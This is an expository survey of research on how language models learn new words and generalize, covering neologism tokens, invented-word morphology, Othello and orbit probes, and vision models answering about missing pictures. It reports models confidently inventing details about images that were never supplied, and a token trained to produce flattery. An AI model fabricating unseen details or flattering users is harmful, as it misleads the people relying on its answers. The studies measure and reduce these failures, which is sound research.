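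The models had already learned that plural nouns take plural verbs and how pictures relate to captions. The experiment shows that these two kinds of knowledge were connected well enough for a picture to determine whether the verb after a new word was singular or plural. It covers only two related models, few images and one language, so it shows that such a connection can exist but not how common it is.

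### Asking a model what a new word means

A new token can also stand for a way of answering. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added tokens to the model Gemma-3-4B-IT for seven concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers. They added "Give me a [token] answer" after each of 700 questions and trained the token's vector to make answers with the desired property more likely than the model's usual ones. They then tested the token on 100 other questions.

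They measured success as the share of the gap between the model's normal answers and the teaching examples that the token closed:

(score with the token − normal score) / (score of the teaching examples − normal score)

For example, the model normally wrote 42.9 sentences per answer, and the teaching examples for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. Closing 98% of that gap corresponds to answers of about two sentences. The average share closed over the seven concepts was 92%.

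The researchers then asked the model what each token meant, although no teaching example had described its meaning. To check the replies, they replaced the token in the request with one of the model's synonyms and measured the effect.

| Concept | Starting word for the vector | Gap closed by the token | Synonyms the model gave | Gap closed by the best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | accurate | 36% | detailed, extensive, lengthy, prolific | 24% |
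| Short answers | accurate | 105% | exact, precise, accurate, identical | 58% |
| Single sentence | accurate | 98% | statement, declaration, record, text | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | 103% | solitary, lone, isolated, single | 5% |
| Flattery | single | 103% | unmatched, unrivaled, uncommon, unique | 33% |
| Refusal | single | 95% | ineffective, unproductive, inefficient, nonfunctional | 44% |
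| Wrong answers | single | 103% | small, tiny, little, mini | 24% |

Several of these lists fit the starting word better than the concept. "Solitary" and "lone" are synonyms of "single" but have nothing to do with using the word "like" often. Similarly, "small" and "tiny" fit the starting word but don't describe wrong answers. Some of these replies therefore probably reflect the vector's starting point rather than its effect after training.

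Longer descriptions worked better. The researchers asked 12 open questions about each token and had a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, summarize the replies as an instruction. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average. However, the questions also included the request "Give me a ... answer" with the token in the blank, so the token may have changed the style of the replies as well as their content. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the summary for the "like" token came from the model's frequent use of the word, not from a description of it.

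A description can also pass this check without being accurate. The summary for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, but its instructions included replying with a random word or a random string of characters, which is a different kind of wrong answer from a plausible error.

The most curious synonym was "lack", which the model gave for an early version of the single-sentence token. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced Gemini-2.5-Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had never had the token. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms" because they affect models in ways people would not expect from their meaning.

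### Where a learned token differs from an English word

In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained one token for short answers and another for answers suited to schoolchildren. The tokens did not combine easily, although English words for the same two properties do. The token for schoolchildren closed 69.2% of the gap when used alone, but only 23.4% with the other token. When asked to explain this token, the model sometimes produced nonexistent words such as "poornessily". The researchers suggest that these were failed attempts to output the token itself, which had not appeared in any training answer.

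The failure to combine may come from the training data. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) taught a small model new operations on strings of digits, such as moving the last digit to the front (472 becomes 247). They used 20 new vectors per operation, and many of the teaching examples combined the new operation with ones the model already knew. The model could then combine it with a known operation left out of those examples, with an average accuracy of 85% for one new operation and 72% for the other. It could also use both new operations together, although the researchers had trained their vectors separately.

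A token trained to make a model produce a behavior may not let the model recognize that behavior. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) wanted tokens that a model could use as names for undesired traits. In pilot runs, they trained some tokens only with requests of the form "Give me a ... answer". In 11 of 12 combinations of model, concept and training method, the token failed tests of whether the model could use it to identify answers with the trait. Tokens trained on direct questions, such as whether a given answer contained the trait, nearly always passed.

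Africa and Holmes then used such tokens as labels while further training models on examples with an undesired trait, such as reckless sports advice. For comparison, they also used a label that described the trait in English. The models learned to associate the trait with the label. When a user later typed the English label, one model gave misaligned answers 32% of the time if it had trained with that label, but only 0.1% of the time if it had trained with the token, even though the token stood for the same trait.

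A new token without a learned meaning did not have this effect. When the researchers repeated the procedure with an untrained token that had the vector of the word "thing", typing "thing" in two of the three models brought the trait back almost as strongly as the token did. But the trained vector was not the only cause of the separation, because before the further training, two of the models still responded to some typed prompts much as they did to the token.

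### Does the ability lie in the vector or in the model?

A new vector contains thousands of numbers (4,096 for each token in Park and colleagues' experiment), and training can adjust all of them to fit a few examples. A success may therefore come more from the vector than from the frozen model.

A single vector can store a lot of information. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained one vector for each text and placed it before the first word of a frozen model's input. Llama-3.1-8B then reproduced texts of up to 1,568 tokens almost perfectly. For random words, the limit was 792 tokens. A model cannot predict random words from its knowledge of language, so nearly all of that information must have been in the vector. The 15 captions for each of Studdiford and Misra's words contain only about 100 words.

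But stored captions would not determine which verb a model should write in a sentence unlike any of them. The more serious possibility is that a trained vector drives the network into unusual states that happen to produce good answers. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found that trained vectors placed before the input can be very effective even in networks with untrained weights. A good score alone therefore does not show that the ability came from the network's original training.

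The most direct control is to teach the word to an untrained copy of the network. Elman's test with "zog" lacked this kind of check, and neither Kim and Smolensky nor Studdiford and Misra report this control. Studdiford and Misra's interventions partly make up for its absence, because they used internal directions found with real nouns before the new vectors existed. The interventions would probably not have worked on a vector that bypassed the model's normal handling of agreement.

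Another control is to assign the pictures to the two new words at random. The vectors would have as many free numbers as before, but there would be no consistent difference to learn, so accuracy on verbs should fall to 50%. The experimental failure with "blork" similarly suggests that a free vector can't produce just any behavior. If it could, training should have found one that fitted the verb's arbitrary preferences.

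The tester must also keep the test sentences out of the decision about when to stop training. Kim and Smolensky chose the stopping point with half of their test contexts and reported results on the other half. Wilson and colleagues used a validation set that included passives and the alternative sentence form. Both teams therefore selected the vector partly for its success outside the teaching sentences. For the words learned from pictures, Studdiford and Misra chose the stopping point using only new pictures and captions that ended just before the new word. No sentence with verb agreement influenced the vector, which makes this result stronger than the one for words learned from text.

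A tester can also avoid fitting by drawing vectors from the regions of known categories, as Misra and Kim did. Each vector had only two free numbers, and no teaching sentence had shaped it, so the vectors' success must come from how the frozen model responds to those regions. This control does not show that a model can find the right region from a few examples, which still requires training.

When a token stands for a way of answering, it is useful to compare it with an ordinary instruction. In Park and colleagues' experiment, an English request for short answers closed 94.8% of the gap, and the token closed 95.5%. The frozen model could evidently write short answers already, and the token only had to trigger them. Hewitt and colleagues also found that trained vectors could become unusually long, so a tester should compare their length with that of ordinary embeddings. Penalizing vector length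 tended to improve the results slightly when training used several forms of request.

Finally, a tester can vary the number of free values. Berthon and colleagues trained between 1 and 200 vectors for each new operation. Accuracy on familiar combinations was nearly perfect with five or more vectors. Accuracy on combinations with the left-out operation, which the model had not practiced, first rose with the number of vectors but fell beyond 20.

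## Do models apply rules to unseen cases or copy similar examples?

A model that correctly forms the plural of an invented word may have learned a general rule, or it may have treated the word like similar words from its training. It may also have learned a partial rule that gives right answers only for inputs close to the training data. Marcus's network, which copied every digit except the last, had learned such a partial rule.

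The dispute over these explanations began in 1986, when David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a small network that produced the past tense of English verbs. It had no separate rule for adding "-ed" and used the same weights for regular and irregular verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland argued that a learner can behave as if it followed a rule without representing one. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince disputed this conclusion in 1988 and favored a mixed account, in which people form regular verbs by rule and irregular ones from memory and by analogy.

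### One invented adjective

For regular patterns, applying a rule and comparing with similar words give the same answer, so *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) examines a pattern that varies. English turns adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness", as in "sensitivity" and "selfishness". Adjectives in "-ish" take "-ness" and most in "-able" take "-ity", but those in "-ive" and "-ous" are much less predictable. The researchers tested GPT-J, an older model with about six billion weights, because its training data is public.

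Two simpler models built from the same data serve as comparisons. The rule-based model finds sounds shared by words with the same ending and combines these patterns into increasingly general rules. A rule's reliability is the share of matching words that follow it, adjusted for the number of words it covers. The most reliable rule that matches a new adjective determines its ending.

The example-based model has no rules. It stores every adjective together with its noun, and adds up how similar the new adjective *x* is to the stored adjectives that take each ending. In simplified form:

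support(ending) = Σⱼ nⱼ · similarity(x, j)

The sum runs over the stored adjectives *j* with that ending. The weight *nⱼ* is either 1, so that each noun counts once, or the number of times the noun occurs in the training data.

The rule-based model turns the invented adjective "pepulative" into "pepulativity" by applying a rule that adjectives in "-tive" take "-ity". The example-based model also predicts "pepulativity" if each distinct noun counts once, because the training data contains 88 nouns in "-ity" from adjectives in "-lative" and only 27 in "-ness". If every occurrence counts, it predicts "pepulativeness", because "pepulative" closely resembles "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the data, compared with 26 for "manipulativity".

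One neighbor can outweigh the rest, as these invented numbers show. Suppose that "manipulative" has a similarity of 0.5 to "pepulative", that all other adjectives in "-lative" have a similarity of 0.1, and that each of their nouns occurs 50 times. Counting each noun once gives "-ity" a support of 9.2 and "-ness" 3.1. Counting every occurrence gives "-ity" 448 and "-ness" 902.

GPT-J preferred "pepulativeness". A partial rule would most likely give "pepulativity", since "pepulative" looks like an ordinary adjective ending in "-tive". A partial rule would differ from a full rule only for words that depart from the training data.

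For "friquish", all these accounts predict "friquishness". But with one of the 12 prompts, GPT-J preferred "turgeishity" and "prienishity" as the nouns for "turgeish" and "prienish", although no noun in "-ishity" appeared in the researchers' counts. In the preprint of the study, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) suggest that the start of the word influenced the model, even though it has no bearing on the ending.

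### Which model matches GPT-J best?

The researchers used 50 invented adjectives for each of four endings and checked that neither the adjectives nor their nouns occurred in the training data. For each adjective, they compared the probabilities GPT-J gave the two possible nouns. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each simpler model made the same choice as GPT-J.

| Adjective ending | Rules, each noun counts once | Rules, every occurrence counts | Examples, each noun counts once | Examples, every occurrence counts |
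|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

On "-able" and "-ish", all four versions always made the same choice, so these endings cannot distinguish them. On "-ive" and "-ous", the example-based model that counts every occurrence matched GPT-J best. Its lead was statistically significant for "-ous" but not for "-ive", where it was only 2.6 points ahead of the rule-based model that counts every occurrence. The example-based model that counts each noun once matched worst on both endings. The results therefore support an explanation based on similarity only if it also counts every occurrence, and even the best model failed to predict about three in ten of GPT-J's choices.

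Hofmann and colleagues then looked for rules in the regular classes. One candidate, which the preprint writes out, is to add "-ness" after "-ed", "-ing", "-ish" or "-less". In theories of this kind, the mind builds regular nouns when it needs them and does not store them, so it should make no difference how common a noun is. The researchers took nouns whose alternative form never occurred in the training data and measured GPT-J's confidence by:

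ln P(form in the data) − ln P(alternative form)

Hofmann and colleagues compared nouns that occurred at most ten times with those that occurred more than 100 times. GPT-J was more confident about the common nouns in all ten classes of adjectives and with every prompt. The difference was larger in classes where "-ity" and "-ness" competed more. They concluded that GPT-J did not use a rule for any of the classes.

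This goes further than the evidence. The result shows that GPT-J stores information about individual nouns it has seen, but a model could store "selfishness" and still use a rule for "friquishness". Training rewards a language model for predicting common strings, so common nouns would probably have an advantage even in a model with a perfect rule for new nouns. It is still unknown whether the model applies a rule to regular invented words or copies similar examples.

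People seem to generalize differently. In one test, 22 native speakers chose between the two nouns for each invented adjective. The example-based model that counts each noun once best predicted their majority choice, matching it for 76% of the adjectives ending in "-ive" and 64% of those ending in "-ous". GPT-J matched it for 63% and 50%, and GPT-4 for 44% and 40%.

Hofmann and colleagues argue that people can ignore how often each word occurs when they judge a new one, while language models cannot. The figures for GPT-4 are weak evidence for this because, with only 50 adjectives per ending, neither figure differs reliably from chance. The researchers also had to ask GPT-4 directly which noun it preferred, because they had no access to its probabilities. In the experiment on "a" and "an", the models' answers to direct questions were a poor guide to what they wrote.

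### Plurals in four languages

Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, tested six models and 160 native speakers on the plurals of invented words in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish, with 30 words and 40 speakers per language. The speakers averaged 84.8% in English, 90.9% in Catalan, 94.8% in Greek and 95.7% in Spanish.

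BERT failed almost completely in every language. The other five models, including GPT-4 and Grok 3, did not differ significantly from people overall and outperformed them in English. Four models got every Spanish word right. The models were least accurate in Catalan, the language with the fewest speakers. The number of speakers predicted accuracy better than a measure of grammatical complexity did, but four languages are too few to separate the two influences with confidence.

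The high scores are weak evidence that the models apply rules, because the researchers made each invented word by changing a consonant at the start of a real one. "Pocket" became "bocket", "napkin" became "capkin" and "hospital" became "rospital". A model gets "bockets" right whether it follows the plural pattern of the nearest real word or adds "-s" to everything.

"Sungus" is one of the few test words that could show whether an answer came from a rule or from analogy. Its regular plural is "sunguses", but the similar word "fungus" has the plural "fungi". Some people and some models answered "sungi", which the researchers counted as an error but which is evidence of analogy in both groups. Many adults likewise gave Berko "glang" as the past tense of "gling", which is also evidence of analogy. A test with many such words would show more about how people and models form their answers than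 a test with words like "bocket", though scores would probably be lower.

### Spanish verbs with two stems

Averages can also hide a difference between models and people. The Spanish verb "poner" ("to put") uses the stem "pong-" in "pongo" ("I put") and in all six forms of the present subjunctive, such as "ponga" and "pongas". The other five forms of the present indicative use "pon-", as in "pones" ("you put"). Nothing in the meaning or the sounds obviously connects "I put" with the subjunctive, so learners have to learn the grouping from the verbs.

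In *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026) trained five kinds of small transformer on Spanish verbs. Three kinds processed grammatical labels such as "first person" and "singular" as unordered, and two processed them as part of a sequence. When 10% of the training verbs had the two-stem pattern, which is close to the natural share, the first three kinds produced 68–70% of forms correctly for real verbs outside the training data. The other two produced 59% and 53% correctly.

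The researchers then used 15 invented verbs from a 2015 experiment with 107 Spanish speakers. Each question gave two forms of a verb and asked for a third. The stems alternated in new ways, such as between "bus-" and "but-". The table shows the percentage of answers with the stem that the pattern of "poner" requires. The models' figures are for training with 10% two-stem verbs.

| Group | "I" form of the indicative | Subjunctive forms |
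|---|---|---|
| Spanish speakers | 37 | 27–29 |
| Three kinds of model with unordered labels | 0–4 | 79–88 |
| Two kinds of model with ordered labels | 47–50 | 47–50 |

All five kinds of model averaged higher than the speakers' 33%, but none behaved like them. The speakers extended the pattern most readily to the "I" form. The models with unordered labels extended it almost only to subjunctive forms, as if they had learned the partial rule that the subjunctive takes a special stem, which covers six of the pattern's seven forms.

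Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues point out that alternations like "bus-" and "but-" do not exist in Spanish, so the models may have had trouble with the sounds rather than the grouping. But that doesn't easily explain why the same models did well with the same sounds in the subjunctive. Invented verbs with the familiar change from "n" to "ng" would test the grouping without introducing an unfamiliar alternation.

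Errors can also come from how a model splits words into tokens. Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Unlike "Likely", "Unlike" is Unlikely*, note that vocabularies usually have different tokens for the same letters at the start of a word and inside one. This makes it harder for models to form new words with certain affixes, although the largest models partly overcome the problem. A model may have learned a rule for prefixes and still fail to produce the correct word.

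### Which kind of feature matters?

Children learn that a ball is round, and later that objects with the same name usually have the same shape. They can then see one object with a new name and extend that name to others of the same shape. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* examines whether small language models learn this more general lesson.

The training sentences had the form "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where "mundi" is a shape, "zeppo" a color and "frell" a texture. All blickets had the same shape but varied in color and texture, and the same was true of 31 other kinds of object. Models with 3.4 to 25.6 million weights chose the correct shape for every trained noun. For new nouns, they were right only about 51% of the time, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

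This failure is less informative than it sounds because the main test required the shape of a new kind of object but never provided it. Even someone who fully understood that names go with shapes could only guess whether a "zull" has the shape "sallo" or a different one.

A follow-up test did give the models the shape by placing "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing" before the question. On average, the correct shape rose from rank 5.65 to rank 4.28 among the possible answers. But it rose almost as far, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The models had become more likely to repeat the shape word without connecting it to "zull".

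Even this may not show that the models failed to learn the general lesson, because the new nouns had untrained embeddings and the models' internal states for them were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.999. When the new nouns were given the embeddings of trained nouns, the similarity fell to 0.735, about the same as among trained nouns. Repeating the follow-up test with these embeddings would show whether the models had not learned the lesson or could not tell the new nouns apart.

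Another experiment gives better evidence of a shortcut. It used one group of nouns with a fixed shape and another with a fixed texture, and each group had its own sentence pattern. For the texture nouns, the models chose the right word 98–100% of the time when the sentence pattern was present, but only 14–24% of the time when they were given just the noun. They had linked the answer to the sentence pattern rather than the noun.

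### The inductive bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize from a few examples in one way rather than another. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use this tendency to test whether a model has learned the structure behind its training data. They briefly train copies of the model on many small new tasks, instead of keeping its weights frozen, and examine how each copy treats inputs outside the few examples it was trained on.

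One example is a walk along a line with five positions. The walk starts at position 1, and each token means a step right (R), a step left (L) or no step. The sequences "R" and "R R L" both end at position 2. For each small task, the tester randomly assigns 0 or 1 to every position and trains a copy of the model on 100 examples. A model that keeps track of the position should give "R" and "R R L" the same answer, whether that is 0 or 1.

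If *x* and *x′* are two sequences and *m(x)* is the answer after training on one of the small tasks, the two measures are:

R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) | same position )

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) | different positions )

R-IB measures whether the model treats equivalent sequences alike, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes different positions. A model that always answered 0 would have a perfect R-IB score but fail completely on D-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 corresponds to an uninformative model.

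They also applied the measures to the board game Othello, where the board replaces the position on the line. The table shows results for a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that, like Elman's network, reads one token at a time. The untrained models started the small tasks with random weights, while the trained ones had first learned to predict moves.

| Model | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
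|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The trained transformer's top-ranked next move was legal 100% of the time in the line task and 99.9% of the time in Othello. But training had made it no better at treating equivalent Othello games alike, and worse at telling different boards apart.

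Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models grouped boards by which moves are legal next, since the models need only that information to predict a legal move. They therefore split D-IB into two parts. The trained transformer scored 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. All five types of network showed this gap. When the researchers trained a model to reconstruct the board, many of its incorrect boards still had exactly the right set of legal moves.

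The probe can make a model look less capable than it is. Vafa and colleagues also trained the models to say which player had more pieces on the board. The transformer that had first learned to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the one that started from random weights. The first transformer clearly had useful information about the board, even though its probe scores were no better than the other's. The results may differ because the probe assigns arbitrary labels to boards, while similar boards have similar answers in the piece-counting task. The probe scores also depend on the number of examples in each small task. With 500 examples instead of 100, the trained transformer's D-IB in Othello rose from 0.62 to 0.85, while its R-IB fell from 0.70 to 0.58.

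### Planets without Newton's law

The best-known experiment in the paper concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the simulated orbits of ten million solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by describing them as ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation went further, because it gives the force between any two bodies:

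F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

Here *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If the transformer had learned to predict orbits the way Newton did, it should need only a few examples to learn to predict the force.

The researchers first trained the model on the true forces at 1% of the points in the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the other points poorly. A simple method did well with the same examples by using the true masses, positions and velocities to find the most similar known points and copying the force from them. The task was therefore possible for a learner with the right description of each point.

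They next trained the transformer to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, and used a program to search for a short formula that fitted the transformer's predictions. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include the distance. With predictions from the simple method, the program found Newton's law all five times.

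Vafa and colleagues say the transformer uses a different law for each sample. But all five formulas describe the predictions of a single retrained model, so they may just be five bad fits to the same complicated function. The safer conclusion is that the model had learned a way of continuing orbits that helped little in predicting forces.

Some versions of the test also required information that the orbits barely contain. A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same path whatever its mass, so a model can't work out the planet's mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem in a further experiment by using two bodies of comparable mass and giving the model two correct answers for every orbit, but the results were still poor.

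### A reply from Stanford

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attributed the transformer's failure to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Neighboring intervals therefore started with unrelated embeddings, and the model had to learn from data that they were close together. It learned this only roughly. The best linear estimate of a coordinate from the trained embeddings had an R² of 0.86, and points on a circular orbit turned into four blurry clouds.

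Liu and colleagues gave new, smaller models the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up quickly when a model continued an orbit from its own predictions, so they added random noise to the positions during training. This made the models more robust. They also varied how many earlier positions the model could use and checked how well a linear formula could recover different quantities from its internal states.

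| Positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model given 100 past positions seemed to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler would have done, while the model given two seemed to calculate the force, as Newton would have done. The first model predicted orbits more accurately, so anyone judging by accuracy would have picked the wrong model as the Newtonian one.

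The result for two positions follows largely from the task. If Δt is the time between positions and *a* is the acceleration, the next position is approximately:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2 r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it toward the sun. A model given only two positions therefore needs something equivalent to the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. All orbits in this experiment had the same sun, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position, and the model didn't have to learn how gravity changes with mass.

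Liu and colleagues did not repeat the inductive bias probe on their models, which Vafa and colleagues had used to test whether a model would use the force in a new task. Liu and colleagues' method shows only that a model's states contain the force. They speculate that a Newtonian model would perform better in situations far from its training data. Orbits around a heavier sun, or around two suns, would test this directly.

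### Why a right answer is often not enough

A right answer can support one account over the other only if applying a rule and copying similar examples would produce different answers. They would for "pepulative" and "sungus", but not for "bocket" and "friquish". To find words like the first two, a researcher has to know which similar words the model saw in training and how often, which is why Hofmann and colleagues chose a model with public training data.

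Even then, the comparison is between particular versions of each account. With a flexible enough measure of similarity, an example-based model can give the same answers as any rule. For example, if it gives a similarity of 1 to all adjectives with the same ending and 0 to all others, it picks the noun ending that is more common in that group, as a rule for the whole group would. The results for GPT-J therefore favor one measure of similarity over one method of learning rules, and a better rule-based model could still reverse the ranking.

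Changing the training data would be a more direct test. A researcher could train two copies of a small model, one with and one without the word "manipulativeness", and compare their choices for "pepulative". If removing the word changed the answer to "pepulativity", the model must have relied on that similar word. If the model had a rule for all adjectives in "-tive", its answer should hardly change, because it would have learned the rule from many other words.

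To tell whether a model has learned a full rule or a partial one, the tester has to try cases that are progressively less like the training data and record where the answers begin to fail. Adding more familiar test items does not help. The Othello models almost always chose legal moves, and only a different task showed that they often failed to distinguish boards with the same legal moves.

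## What does a model's answer to a blank input show?

Testers use blank inputs for two purposes. If they remove one part of the input, such as a picture, the model's score shows how well it can do the task without that part. If they replace the whole test item with a blank, the output shows which answers the model favors without any evidence, and testers can correct for that preference.

### Questions about missing pictures

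Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them to models with no picture attached. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers call such an answer a mirage. For example, Gemini-3-Pro read the number "BYR 3342" off a nonexistent Texas license plate and counted 98 people in a nonexistent crowd.

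A mirage can still earn points on a multiple-choice test. The researchers ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images, using the same prompts, and defined:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 academic questions in MMMU-Pro without images, or 47.9%. With images it got 76.0%. Its mirage score is the ratio of the two, 47.9 / 76.0, or about 63%. The models' average mirage scores were between 70% and 80%. Averages for the benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

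The mirage score does not correct for lucky guesses. MMMU-Pro questions have four options, so random guessing gets 25% of them right. Subtracting 25 points from both of GPT-5.1's accuracies lowers the ratio from 63% to 45%. Asadi and colleagues also stress that accuracy without images was always larger than the gain from adding them. On the yes/no questions of VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, this is almost guaranteed, because random guessing gets 50% and images can add at most 50 points.

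The researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed all the leading image models they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model must therefore have inferred many of the answers from the wording of the questions and options, rather than getting them right by luck.

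The instructions also affect the result. When the prompt told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, accuracy fell in 23 of the 30 MMMU-Pro subjects and rose in five. The researchers suggest that the model works differently when it proceeds as if an image were present. However, the new prompt also asked for a reason, which could have affected accuracy too.

To compare models on questions that need the image, the researchers removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without it. This left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. But random guessing alone would have led to many of these removals. With four options, the chance that at least one of three independent guesses is right is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, even if every question requires the image.

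The filter also keeps questions that are very hard, have a wrong answer key, or have wording that misleads all three models. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% on all questions to 15.4% on the remaining ones, which is below the 20% expected from guessing. Its score on the remaining questions is therefore not a clean measure of how well it uses images.

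### Does the model register that the picture is blank?

A model can invent an answer about a blank picture even when its hidden states distinguish that picture from a real one. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) tested nine open models on 1,000 questions each, replacing every picture with a black one. A simple classifier trained on the models' hidden states told black pictures from real ones with at least 99% accuracy in every model. Yet the share of black pictures for which a model invented an answer ranged from 1.1% for Qwen3-VL-32B to 99.4% for Molmo2-4B.

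The classifier had an easy task because a black picture looks the same whatever the question. Its success shows that the hidden states contain information about the missing picture, but not that the model uses it when answering. Hong and Quan therefore also tested the model's output. They measured whether the black picture made statements such as "The image is completely black" much more probable, whether it changed the model's predictions for the next words, and whether the model declined to answer.

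In 28.1% of the 9,000 cases, the black picture made statements about a black image more probable and changed the predictions for the answer, but the model still invented an answer. In 47.8%, the picture had both effects and the model declined to answer. In another 18.6%, statements about a black image became more probable, but the predictions for the answer hardly changed. In the last 5.6%, those statements did not become much more probable. An earlier version of the paper gave the first figure as 75.9% because it had counted many explicit refusals as invented answers.

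Reading the answers would not reveal most of these cases. Two people examined a sample of the responses and found that 20 of the 25 from the first group were direct answers with no hint that the picture was blank.

The kind of blank also mattered. With random noise instead of black, the share of invented answers rose from 46% to 68% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but fell from 40% to 9% for the 72-billion-parameter version.

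### Why training permits answers without a picture

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the training loss. Let *A* be the answer, *Q* the question and *V* the picture, and let *H* measure the uncertainty that remains about the answer. They prove that the best model that ignores pictures has a higher loss than the best model overall by exactly:

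H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the picture always shows which is right. Ignoring the picture adds only 0.33 to the average loss if the question alone makes one answer 90% likely, compared with 0.69 if it leaves both equally likely. Training therefore creates little pressure to use pictures when the question alone usually predicts the answer. Ordinary training data also contains no questions with missing or mismatched pictures, so the loss does not depend on how the model answers them.

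The researchers added such cases to the training data. They paired each question with its correct picture, a blank one, a wrong picture of the same kind, and a wrong picture of a different kind, and trained the models to decline to answer in the last three cases. This training, together with a preliminary stage that taught the models to match questions with pictures, reduced the share of mirages on blank and wrong pictures from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong pictures of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The training also led four versions of one model to decline between 3.5% and 25% of questions that had the correct picture.

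### Being able to ignore the picture

A model that scores high without pictures may still use them when they are provided. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MMMU-Pro rose by 28 points when it received the images, so it must have used many of them. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

Researchers made the same mistake earlier with text. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not be enough, since the answer depends on how the two sentences are related. But the people who wrote the hypotheses often used certain words for certain answers, and a model trained only on hypotheses can learn these habits. Researchers call a model trained on only part of the input a partial-input baseline.

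Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained one model on hypotheses alone and another on both premises and hypotheses. On SNLI, a large collection of premise-hypothesis pairs, the first reached 70% accuracy and the second 91%. The 70% could mean that the second model also relied mostly on the hypothesis. To test this, they kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the correct answer changed.

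In one example, the hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original premise contradicted this by placing the girl in a lush green field, and the new premise implied it by placing her on an ox in the Sahara. The researchers chose examples that a simpler model, usually the hypothesis-only one, had answered correctly before the change. A model that relied on the same clues would therefore tend to get the changed examples wrong.

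The model trained on both sentences got 76–90% of the rewritten examples right for five of the six ways in which the answer could change, but only 42% when it changed from "neither" to "implies". So the model did use the premise in most cases, although clues in the hypothesis sometimes determined its answer. Srikanth and Rudinger tested only one type of model, but their logic applies generally. If a model succeeds with partial input, a shortcut exists, but we can only tell whether a model given the full input uses that shortcut by changing the part that was removed.

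*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) uses a similar test on models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. The test moves a misleading clue within the record of the agent's actions but leaves the error in place, so any change in the model's answer must come from moving the clue.

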